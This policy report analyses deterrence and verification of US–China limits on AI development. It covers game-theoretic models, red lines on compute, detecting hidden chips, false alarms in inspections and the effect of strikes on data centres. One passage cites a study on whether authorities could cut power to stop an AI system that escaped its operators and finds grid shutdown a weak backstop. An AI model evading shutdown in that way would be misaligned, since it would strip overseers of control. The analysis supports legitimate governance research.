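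Root, also writing for RAND, reaches a bleaker result. In a single-round game between the United States and China, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium (the outcome that neither side can improve on by changing only its own policy) is mutual sabotage. Both countries carry out the sabotage and lose growth, whereas MAIM's proponents hope that the threat alone will make sabotage unnecessary.

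Root's game becomes less stable with the addition of repeated rounds, powerful new weapons, or the option of a preemptive strike. Repetition can support restraint when countries expect many more rounds in which to punish cheating, but it can undermine restraint when they can predict when the last round will come, or when an advantage won in one round carries over into the next, as a lead in AI might.

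Shared risk has different effects in different models. In the single-round model by Abraham and colleagues, a large enough risk makes shared restraint stable, and in the last version of Root's model, growing risk makes cooperation possible. Tan's result applies after the race has begun. Together, the three models suggest that governments should agree on the danger early, because fear of it may not stop them once each expects the other to race.

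Neither RAND paper models an enforced agreement. In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries can punish cheating only by accelerating in return, which they note requires a way to detect it. Root includes sabotage, but rivals choose it for their own advantage, not as a penalty for breaking a shared rule.

Reliable sabotage would raise x in the first model, because a country that accelerated alone would be less likely to finish first. With c at 10, restraint becomes stable once x passes 0.375. If x rose above 0.5, restraint would be best whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues call such a high value unrealistic, but they are describing a race without sabotage. Their model also leaves out the damage from a war that sabotage might start.

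### A model with inspectors

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a monitored agreement in which two countries pause their AI development and pay for inspections. If one advances in secret and the other finds out in time, the other restarts its own programme, and neither country attacks.

In Gan's main example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both countries comply, 3.2 if it breaks the agreement and its rival doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. These figures assume a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if both comply, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. With these payoffs, cheating is no better than complying once a secret project has about a 32 per cent chance of being detected in time. At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that mainly wants to remove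 the incentive to cheat might accept those odds, but one that expects a single success to cause extinction would not.

Such a low chance of detection is enough because complying is worth almost as much as winning. Gan assumes that a country that complies keeps half of the control over what follows, so a larger prize also makes compliance more valuable. If control were worth ten times as much, the required chance of detection would rise only to about 66 per cent. In the two worked cases of the deterrence formula, by contrast, V stays at 20 however large G becomes, so the threat has to become almost certain as G grows.

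A state that is losing the race may expect to keep less than half of control. Gan finds that the agreement remains worth keeping for 19 months if the leader would win 50 per cent of control in a race, but for only about three months if the leader would win 60 per cent.

Even the 19-month agreement is temporary, because computing power keeps growing while AI development stands still. At the start of the pause, a secret project would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but after two years it would need less than six. The countries have to monitor each other more closely as that time shrinks, and after 18.9 months in the main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the numbers behind these dates for illustration, but growing computing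 power makes a pause harder to sustain in general, which strengthens the case for capping chips as well as training runs.

The threat to restart can also lack credibility if racing is very dangerous, because a country that has caught a cheat will restart only if racing is better than waiting. Gan tests this with the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, in which an immediate race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At those risks, the threat is not credible for about the first six months, because the country would rather wait until safety research has made a race safer.

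This gives supporters of MIRI's treaty an argument for force. A government that expects that an AI race would kill everyone cannot credibly threaten to join one, but its threat to attack a rival's data centres might be credible.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* offers a test for choosing among agreements. An agreement is more stable when it does less to raise the first defector's chance of winning and when both sides would lose more safety if it collapsed. If compliance were checked almost in real time, the defector might have only hours to act decisively.

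### How large the prize is

In all these models, the temptation to race comes from the gap between winning and losing. Fearon, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, argues that this gap is smaller between nuclear powers than many people assume. The winner of an AI race could escape nuclear retaliation only with a disarming first strike, which Fearon doubts AI could provide, or a nearly perfect defence. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because a desperate rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into cities in advance or release them from ships near ports.

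The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains why this kind of vulnerability can be stable. It treats mutual assured destruction as a stag hunt, in which each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. An AI lead would not change that if both sides could still retaliate.

Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome, and states care a great deal about their own survival.

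A big AI lead is still a large prize. A country that had one could overpower states without nuclear weapons, which is most states, and might seize marginal territory from nuclear-armed ones. Fearon also accepts that AI could weaken nuclear forces as they are now deployed and set off a dangerous effort to rebuild them.

Fearon concludes that the likely prize does not justify preemptive attacks. A smaller prize makes a breach less tempting, but it also gives other states less reason to carry out their threats. In the weaker case above, cutting the prize from 100 to 40 reduces the punishment needed to deter a breach from 130 to 16 if nothing else changes. If other states also become less willing to attack, so that w falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the punishment needed rises to 216. Deterrence may become harder as the prize shrinks, although a successful breach would also do less harm.

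Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI systems might pursue aims of their own. Yudkowsky could accept everything in the chapter and still want a treaty backed by force, because he fears that nobody will control the system. He expects the result to be extinction, but a violator acts on the prize it expects. Persuading governments of the danger could make threats unnecessary, but if that failed, enforcers would face a rival that still expects to gain.

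### What Delaney's 25 per cent measures

Delaney's estimate of about 25 per cent is the chance that all three premises hold: China expects to lose nearly all its power, China delays American AI by at least six months, and the United States then backs down. It is not the chance that deterrence succeeds. The chance that the first two premises both hold is 42 per cent.

An American government that accepted these numbers might not be deterred. If it treated 42 per cent as the chance that its project would fail, a prize of 100 would still be worth 58 before subtracting any losses, well above the 20 it gets from complying. A six-month delay is also much less serious than failure.

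The first premise is a judgement about how China will see the prize. In its favour, Delaney argues that automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive one and that Chinese spies would probably see this happening. The main reason against it, which resembles Fearon's, is that dozens of nuclear warheads might survive even a very capable attack. Delaney also distinguishes being able to defeat China from being able to do so with negligible losses. The United States might be able to defeat China and still decide that a confrontation was not worth it.

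On the second premise, the argument that China would resort to sabotage is that it cannot trust the United States to leave its government in place. But China may hold back because it fears retaliation or expects to catch up by copying or stealing American models. It may also never see a clear moment to act, and attacking a rival's civilian AI projects would break with established practice.

The third premise rests partly on the preferences of American voters, who probably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. The United States would also find it easier to stop if China offered to limit its own AI. However, American hawks might refuse to yield, and China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

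Modest changes in the premises' probabilities greatly change their product. If each premise were 80 per cent likely, the product would be 51 per cent; at 50 per cent each, it would be about 13 per cent. Delaney describes the premises as largely independent but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Suppose an American promise of severe retaliation lowered the second premise from 60 per cent to 40 and the third from 60 to 30. With the first still at 70 per cent, the product would fall to about 8 per cent. The estimate therefore depends partly on policies that either government could change.

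### How leaders see the stakes

Public evidence about what Chinese leaders believe is thin. Published Chinese policy largely fits the outside accounts described earlier, in which using AI across the economy matters more than reaching AGI first. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets for AI applications of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. But in April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, called for attention to developing general AI and preventing its risks. Xi's call in November 2026 for AI to stay under human control also suggests concern about the technology. None of these statements describes a rival's superintelligence as a threat to China's survival, which is the belief that MAIM requires.

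Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could fail to see an American breakthrough coming. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese security analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. This is a reasonable planning assumption, but they offer no evidence from China for it. Public documents cannot settle whether it is true, because a plan for economic growth reveals little about what military planners fear, and a government that felt vulnerable might not want to advertise it.

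American officials talk more openly about the lead as a matter of security, as Bessent did after the Shenzhen summit. Participants in RAND's war game played the American side, so the game is evidence only of American thinking. CNAS (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, examines how either country might gain or lose power as AGI develops, from when neither has it to when both do. It notes that the two leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The talks suggest that both leaders take AI seriously, but not that they agree on what an AI lead would bring.

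The models usually assume that both countries agree on how large the prize is. Deterrence is weakest when the country most able to break out expects an immense prize and the country that would have to stop it expects a modest one, because the first is strongly tempted and the second makes hardly any threat. The public evidence suggests, though not firmly, that this is the case now, with the United States in the lead and China as the enforcer. Chinese leaders could quickly change their minds if an American project began to show dramatic results. But the United States would have had no clear warning before it started, and China would have to decide in a hurry whether to attack a project that was already close to success.

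## Can a breach be defined and detected in time?

A threat to disable computing power deters violations only if other states can detect them early enough to act. In the previous section's formula, d is the chance of detection, which was assumed to be 95 per cent for the stronger of the two example threats. Whether any government could get near that figure depends first on what the rule forbids.

### Where to draw the line

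A good red line is clear, visible from outside and early enough for other states to act. None of the main candidates does well on all three.

| Red line | How clear | How visible to other states | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in one place | Clear, once the parties agree how to compare different chips | Large sites are visible, small ones much less so | Months or years before a dangerous system |
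| Operations in one training run | Clear on paper, but a developer can split a run or relabel part of it | Only through records or inspectors | Early if the cap is low |
| Measured capabilities | Depends on the test | Only if the developer shares results | Late, because the system already exists |
| Intelligence recursion | Unclear | Barely visible | Very late |

The limits that are easiest to monitor are also the least directly tied to what governments fear, which is an AI system that designs its own successors. A large data center is easy to detect, for example, but it is harmless if it only serves customers.

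Limits on measured capabilities look like a sensible compromise, and AI companies are discussing a version of them. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Laboratories would cross each limit only after getting better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing his company's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but listed drawbacks to using it as a limit.

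One problem is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. A cap on loss would have treated them the same. A developer can also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, which would presumably worsen its loss on ordinary text. They still think such limits would be useful alongside others. For a treaty between rivals, the bigger difficulty is that the developer measures the loss, on a model that nobody else has seen.

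Any limit on a scale is open to salami tactics, the small steps that Abecassis warned of in the case of Taiwan. A state that exceeds its chip cap by 5 per cent, and then adds another 5 per cent each month, is about 80 per cent over after a year, though no single month's increase looks worth a war. A numerical cap at least lets other states say when the first breach happened, which they could not do if the limit were on intelligence recursion.

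### Automated research arrives by degrees

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how gradual the change is. In March 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 23 per cent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they completed 46 per cent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours, and that the mix of tasks changed over the period. Part of the rise may therefore come from researchers choosing better what to delegate.

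The agents' performance also varies by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that they succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. People still set the priorities. In September Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully after working for four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

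Anthropic uses a different measure, by which Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Rundown AI also cites the evaluation group METR, which found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

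A rival whose red line was fully autonomous research would have had nothing to respond to in March or October, and it is hard to say when it would. The line might be crossed when 80 per cent of the research is automated, or when 95 per cent is and one employee still approves each experiment. A company could keep that employee in place for years and truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous. The figures are also public only because the companies chose to publish them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to let several outside organisations place evaluators inside the company. That would make its figures more trustworthy to Americans, but the plan does not include Chinese officials.

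A more practical approach may be to measure what the chips are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their example, a company slows down by cutting the first category from 66 per cent of its compute to 20 per cent. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, and estimate that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If that is a share of all the company's compute, a company with a million chips could still misuse 60,000 of them.

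Hendrycks and Khoja use examples to argue that vague red lines can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Outsiders don't know how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Courts also apply words like "reasonable", and people adjust their behaviour to them. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" means too little to serve as a threshold, but think governments could begin with a rough line, clarify it through continuing talks and, if talks failed, use early, mild sabotage to show that someone had crossed it.

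A vague threat can deter. But when an attacker blacks out a city, everyone knows it, including the attacker, while a company whose agents do a little more each month may not know when it has reached recursion. Vagueness also works by making people keep well away from the line, and the leading laboratories are already close to this one and moving towards it in their ordinary work. The threat would have to make them turn back, which is harder than making them stay away.

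### Whether compute still tracks capability

Red lines based on chips avoid this problem if chips are a good guide to what a country can build. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they are. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he gives four reasons why states would misjudge each other's progress: they would watch the wrong things, progress would be too fast for them to follow, the work would be spread over too many places, and spying would itself cause conflict.

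Arnold argues that compute, chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, and that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had cost so much less than its American counterparts.

Experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) support the general point. Patel and Han trained small models using the published methods and public data of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Satellites cannot detect either kind of improvement. The largest runs used only 10^19 operations, so the relative size of the two gains may differ at the frontier.

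DeepSeek is a weaker example than it looks. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, whose training took about three times as many operations as the MIRI draft would allow, so only a looser cap would have permitted it.

Loose caps have since become harder to defend. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would not have had to report those training runs under the American executive order of 2023, since revoked, which set its reporting threshold at that level.

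On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous, if they were not already. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's strongest models took more than 10^26 operations, and that even with the better methods of 2026 a developer would need about that many to match Claude Fable 5.

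If algorithms improve threefold a year, as the MIRI draft assumes, a cap of 10^24 FLOP will prevent the training of models as capable as today's frontier models for about four years. If they improve sixfold a year, it will do so for about two and a half years. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would already allow much of today's frontier.

A limit on the total number of chips should hold up better than a limit on single training runs. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and a laboratory with few chips can run only a few. But a small hidden project could still use any discoveries that others make public.

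### How much warning other states would get

Arnold's second problem is that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what was happening. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would be "plenty of time to disrupt". This addresses the worry about a takeoff within days, but it doesn't show that months would be enough to detect and disrupt one.

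Detection comes in time if D + R < B. Here D is the time other states need to notice the breach, R is the time they need to decide and act, and B is the breakout time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they have the same chance m of noticing each month. The chance that they notice in time is then

d = 1 − (1 − m)^(B − R)

If they need a month to respond and have a 10 per cent chance of noticing a breach each month, the chance of detecting it in time, d, is 69 per cent when the breakout time is a year and 41 per cent when it is six months. To raise d to the 95 per cent assumed in the stronger threat, the monthly chance of noticing, m, would have to be 24 per cent with a breakout time of a year and nearly double that, 45 per cent, with six months.

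Breakout time depends heavily on where the red line is. A low cap on chips might give other states a year or more, while a line at recursion gives them only as long as the recursion takes. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that recursion would take months, the later line could still work, but only for a government that already has spies inside the laboratory when recursion begins. METR's estimate is a reason for some caution, since it suggests that research was speeding up well before anyone had fully automated it.

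### Finding hidden and scattered chips

The third problem is that work on superintelligence will be spread over many laboratories and sites. Arnold counted at least a dozen American laboratories building frontier models, plus several in Europe. He thought that China would find monitoring easier than the United States would, because security in American laboratories is lax and an open society is easier to spy on. This imbalance helps deterrence if the United States leads and China has to deter it, but an agreement would require both countries to monitor each other well.

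Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three jobs: stopping misuse of the chips that inspectors already watch, keeping track of newly made chips, and finding hidden chips. They judge the first two feasible even under a strict cap. To stop misuse, inspectors can use the methods in the MIRI draft and, as a last resort, have the whole building switched off. New chips can be traced because TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and three firms make the fast memory they need. A secret factory for frontier chips is not practical today.

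Finding hidden chips is the first part of detection to fail. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s), mainly by their cooling equipment. Below that size, data centres become harder to tell apart from other buildings. The research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government with spies would find more. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China but couldn't identify particular owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of small companies and unknown buyers.

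A site near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect, like the smelter in the earlier example, could train a model on the scale of most of 2026's Claude models in about four months. It would also need the right algorithms and data, and it would have few chips left over for experiments.

Power use can also help reveal a breach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which is hard to take from a public grid unnoticed. But a state could generate its own power, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. The work a chip does per watt also grows about 1.6-fold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year as well, in three years a 10-megawatt site could do what takes about 110 such sites now. If good tracking of new chips kept the violator from getting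 better hardware, the site could do the work of only 27.

A violator might also hide its chips in an unusual place, such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal a cluster there, a question that researchers had hardly studied before. Or a violator might spread its chips across many ordinary buildings. Ten one-megawatt buildings hold as many chips as one ten-megawatt building, and better methods of training across sites reduce the disadvantage of splitting them up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that this weakens inspections for undeclared clusters. Whistleblower programmes and records of everyone who has handled each chip should still work, because neither depends on the size of the building. Suppliers' paperwork may also help, since data centres need many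 specialised parts besides chips.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly. The project's forecasters estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader quotes the estimate below *Additional research for Plan A*, which says that members of the team had different intuitions and that considerable uncertainty remains. Of today's 20.2 million chips, that share would be about 20,000 to 280,000. If those chips were as fast as H100s, the smaller project would have to stay hidden for about two months to finish a run of 10^26 operations, and the larger one for about four days. Either would need much longer to build a system far more capable than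 today's.

Most of this danger comes from chips that companies bought before any agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if the parties track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only at the start. But the stock of untracked chips grows every month, so a later agreement would start with more of them to find. Even so, one of Plan A's creators argues in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that a hidden project seems a smaller risk than an open breakdown of the deal, in which nobody needs to hide.

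### Ten false alarms

Besides missing violators, monitors can mistake legitimate activity for a breach. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. Even with good monitoring, false alarms like this are likely to outnumber correct ones.

Suppose a country has 200 large data centres and one of them is breaking the rules. A monitoring method catches 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant sites. On average it will flag about ten of the 199 compliant sites, so a flagged site has about a one-in-twelve chance of being the violator. Every flag is false if nobody is cheating, which should usually be the case under a working agreement.

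A government that attacked every flagged site would destroy ten harmless data centres to stop one project, and would still miss that project one time in ten. If it attacked one flagged site at random, it would nearly always hit a harmless one. Inspecting flagged sites first would greatly improve these odds. The table assumes that inspectors recognise 95 per cent of violators and wrongly condemn 2 per cent of innocent sites.

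| Stage | Chance the violator is still under suspicion | Innocent sites still under suspicion, on average | Share of suspected sites that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 100% | 199 | 0.5% |
| After monitoring | 90% | 10 | 8% |
| After one inspection | 86% | 0.2 | 81% |
| After a second inspection | 81% | 0.004 | 99.5% |

Each stage lets a few more violators escape and uses up some of the breakout time. The last row is also correct only if the two inspections make independent mistakes. If both teams misread the same secret military computer, the second inspection increases confidence without adding any information.

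How much certainty a government needs depends on what it plans to do next. A false alarm that leads to a question causes only some embarrassment, while one that leads to an inspection can disrupt an operator's work for a week. States that rely on spies alone, as in the simplest form of MAIM, may get no further than the second row before they have to choose between attacking and waiting, though good intelligence on a particular site could put them well ahead of these averages. A treaty lets them reach the later rows if the host country admits inspectors. But the MIRI draft lets a country refuse challenge inspections beyond 20 a year, and two rounds of monitoring like this one would use up that allowance.

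### What inspection gives away

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union argued over this kind of allowance in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political rather than technical judgements, weighing how much doubt a government could live with against how much spying it would tolerate. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

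A compute agreement could likewise end up covering only the large sites that satellites can see. That would be tolerable as long as small sites could not produce anything decisive.

Arnold's fourth problem is that watching a rival can itself start a conflict. A spy who checks how close a laboratory is to superintelligence is well placed to steal the method, and each side may spread false information to make its own project look less advanced. Hendrycks and Khoja also blame poor visibility on the race rather than on MAIM. That is fair, but a policy of sabotage makes each mistake more dangerous. Agreed inspections are less provocative than spying, but they still reveal a good deal, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own treaty.

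This exposure is why Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, prefer a cartel to limits on AI itself. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are intertwined throughout the economy. Nuclear inspectors could visit a power station without learning much about the host country's army, but inspectors checking what an AI model was for would need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the government used it.

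The argument is strong against rules about capabilities or military uses. It is weaker against rules about chips, because an inspector can count chips without reading any code. But if a treaty lets declared data centres keep working, inspectors must also find out what the chips are doing, which raises the same problem. Daley describes hardware that could verify how it had been used without disclosing the training process, but he doubts that better tools will settle the matter. An AI system that is better at spotting violations in power readings and network traffic will also be better at inferring secrets from them, so the host has more reason to withhold the data.

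Daley's own test case is less restrictive than a cap. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint body check the records, but both could keep building. Each would get warning of the other's large runs while giving up little freedom. Even this agreement would appeal mainly to countries that don't expect any lead to last, because a country that thought a short lead might be decisive would not want to announce it.

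Vaynman and Volpe write that states can tolerate some cheating if the cheater's advantage is small and cannot be kept secret for long. A strict cap on chips comes closest to meeting both conditions, but it also puts the largest number of ordinary data centres under suspicion and so produces the most false alarms.

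## Can an attack stop a determined violator?

Once other states have found a forbidden project, they have to be able to stop it. The stronger of the two example threats relied on an assumed 95 per cent chance that an attack would do so. The formula treats a project as either stopped or unharmed, but many attacks would set the violator back by months or years, after which it could try again.

How much a delay matters depends on what everyone else does in the meantime. Suppose a violator is nine months ahead of its nearest rival and an attack delays it by two years. If the rival keeps working, the violator ends up 15 months behind and has probably lost the race. But if the rival is keeping to an agreed pause, the violator still finishes first, two years late. A delay that would deter a country in an open race might therefore not deter one that breaks a compute agreement, unless the other parties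 restart their own programmes, attack again or use the time to take away the violator's chips.

### A few very large targets

The argument that an attack could halt a project starts with the concentration of AI hardware. Oracle's planned Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico would draw 2.5 gigawatts, enough for about 1.9 million H100s. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, an essay that models attacks on computing power, estimates that a few dozen sites hold most of a country's AI compute. Mazarr's figure of hundreds of sites is consistent with this because there are also many smaller data centres. But Epoch AI could trace only 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips to particular buildings, so any estimate of concentration is rough.

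Chip production is even more concentrated. The essay says one can count the plants that make and package the most advanced chips "on two hands". Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are also hard to bury.

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iranian drone attacks in March 2026 showed how easily data centres can be damaged. On 1 March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the attacks took offline two of the three Emirati "availability zones" (groups of data centres designed to fail independently). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported outages in banking and payments.

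Amazon first expected the repairs to take at least a day, then warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*). On 15 September, more than six months later, the company said it could not recover data stored only in one of the Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was still offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Cruise missiles had hit the Bahrain site again months after the first attack, so the drones alone do not explain the outage there (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*). Amazon gave no date for reopening either location.

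Most of the customers had meanwhile resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. An AI developer could also restart elsewhere, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training, but it would need far more hardware. A bank's records fit on a small number of spare machines, while a training run that occupied 100,000 chips needs another 100,000, and AI companies already compete for chips. A private company might wait a long time for that many, but a government could take them from other users.

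### Cutting the electricity

Research on a different problem gives reason to doubt Hendrycks's view that cutting a site's power would make missile strikes unnecessary. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether American authorities could turn off the electricity to stop an AI system that had escaped its operators. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law, and that disconnecting a site from the grid is "at best a weak backstop". One reason is backup power, which kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

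Failures of this kind have happened in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres. About 70 left the grid in July 2024 when a high-voltage line failed, and about 40 did so in February 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the blog MishTalk. The sudden fall in demand threatened the grid's stability. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes an episode outside Washington in which 3.1 gigawatts of demand switched to backup in about 30 seconds and lights flickered as far away as Chicago. An attacker who cut the power briefly might therefore harm the neighbours more than the AI project.

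Backup generators are meant for short interruptions, so running them through a long outage would depend on the operator's fuel supply. Some developers are avoiding the grid altogether. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to generate most of their power on site. In July 2026 the gas turbines at one small off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours, and the site ran on diesel. Sites that generate their own electricity also still need fuel from elsewhere. In the same month New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, which may contribute to a delay of years.

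On-site generation gives an attacker the separation from nearby cities that Hendrycks wanted, but it removes the simplest and least violent way to shut the site down.

Colgan and colleagues expect that if a company refused to switch off a system voluntarily, the government would have to go to court. The MIRI draft treaty requires operators to switch off chips whose work inspectors cannot identify, but even a government that wanted to honour that promise might have no quick legal way to make a private company comply. It would need to pass the necessary laws before a dispute arose.

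They also point out that running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and harder to find. An attack on the training site is therefore much more useful before training ends than after.

### How quickly a country can replace its chips

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* tries to measure the delay. It sets the amount of computing power needed to build a given system, adjusts that amount for better algorithms, and projects when each country will have enough. It then removes some of the country's chips and recalculates the date.

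Destroying between 50 and 90 per cent of present-day compute makes little difference, because more chips are made each year than the year before. Suppose a country's stock doubles every year. If an attack destroys 90 per cent of the stock but doesn't affect chip production, the stock returns to its old level in about 11 months. If the attack also cuts production by 90 per cent, recovery takes about three years and four months. Similarly, attacks on the supply chain can cause nearly ten times as much delay in the model as attacks on data centres.

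Attacks on the supply chain work best early, however, while most of the chips a project will need have not been made. By the time powerful systems appear and governments become alarmed, the developer has already installed most of its hardware. An attacker would then have to hit data centres and factories together, or keep destroying new data centres as the violator builds them. Even with such measures, the essay estimates that an attack in the last year before superintelligence would delay it by no more than three years. Its overall estimate of the delay from attacks on compute is roughly one to five years.

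Governments can also reduce the damage by pooling the chips that survive. Suppose the leading company has a quarter of a country's AI compute, and after an attack the government gives it 90 per cent of whatever remains. If the attack destroyed half the country's chips, the company now has 45 per cent of the original total, almost twice what it had before. The attacker has to destroy more than 72 per cent before the company is worse off. According to the essay, a blockade of Taiwan could backfire in this way by frightening the United States into concentrating its compute in one project.

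These results depend on forecasts of chip production and software progress, either of which could be badly wrong. The model also covers only the loss of compute. An attack that killed researchers or crippled the wider economy would cause more delay, but it would be a much larger act of war. Finally, the essay assumes that the violator responds by racing harder, but a government that had just lost most of its data centres might negotiate instead, as MAIM's proponents hope.

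### Spreading out and digging in

A violator that expects an attack can prepare by spreading its training across several sites. Wildeford and Delaney argue that training depends less heavily on any one location than it used to. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could work on the same training run.

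Splitting a project across several sites makes it harder to stop completely. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disabling any one site, and the attempts are independent, it has only a 35 per cent chance of disabling all ten sites of a project split equally among them. If one site survived, it would have a tenth of the original chips, so the attack would still slow the work a great deal. Each of the ten sites would also be easy to find if it were as large as Microsoft's.

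Training across many small, scattered sites would be a bigger problem for attackers, but the first runs to show that it could work were far behind the frontier. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion parameters on computers in five countries. The run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, one-fiftieth of what DeepSeek-V3 needed. Developers have since improved the methods, but a violator using them would probably still have to accept slower training and a smaller model. Those drawbacks matter less the lower an agreement's cap is, because runs that break a low cap are closer to what scattered hardware can manage.

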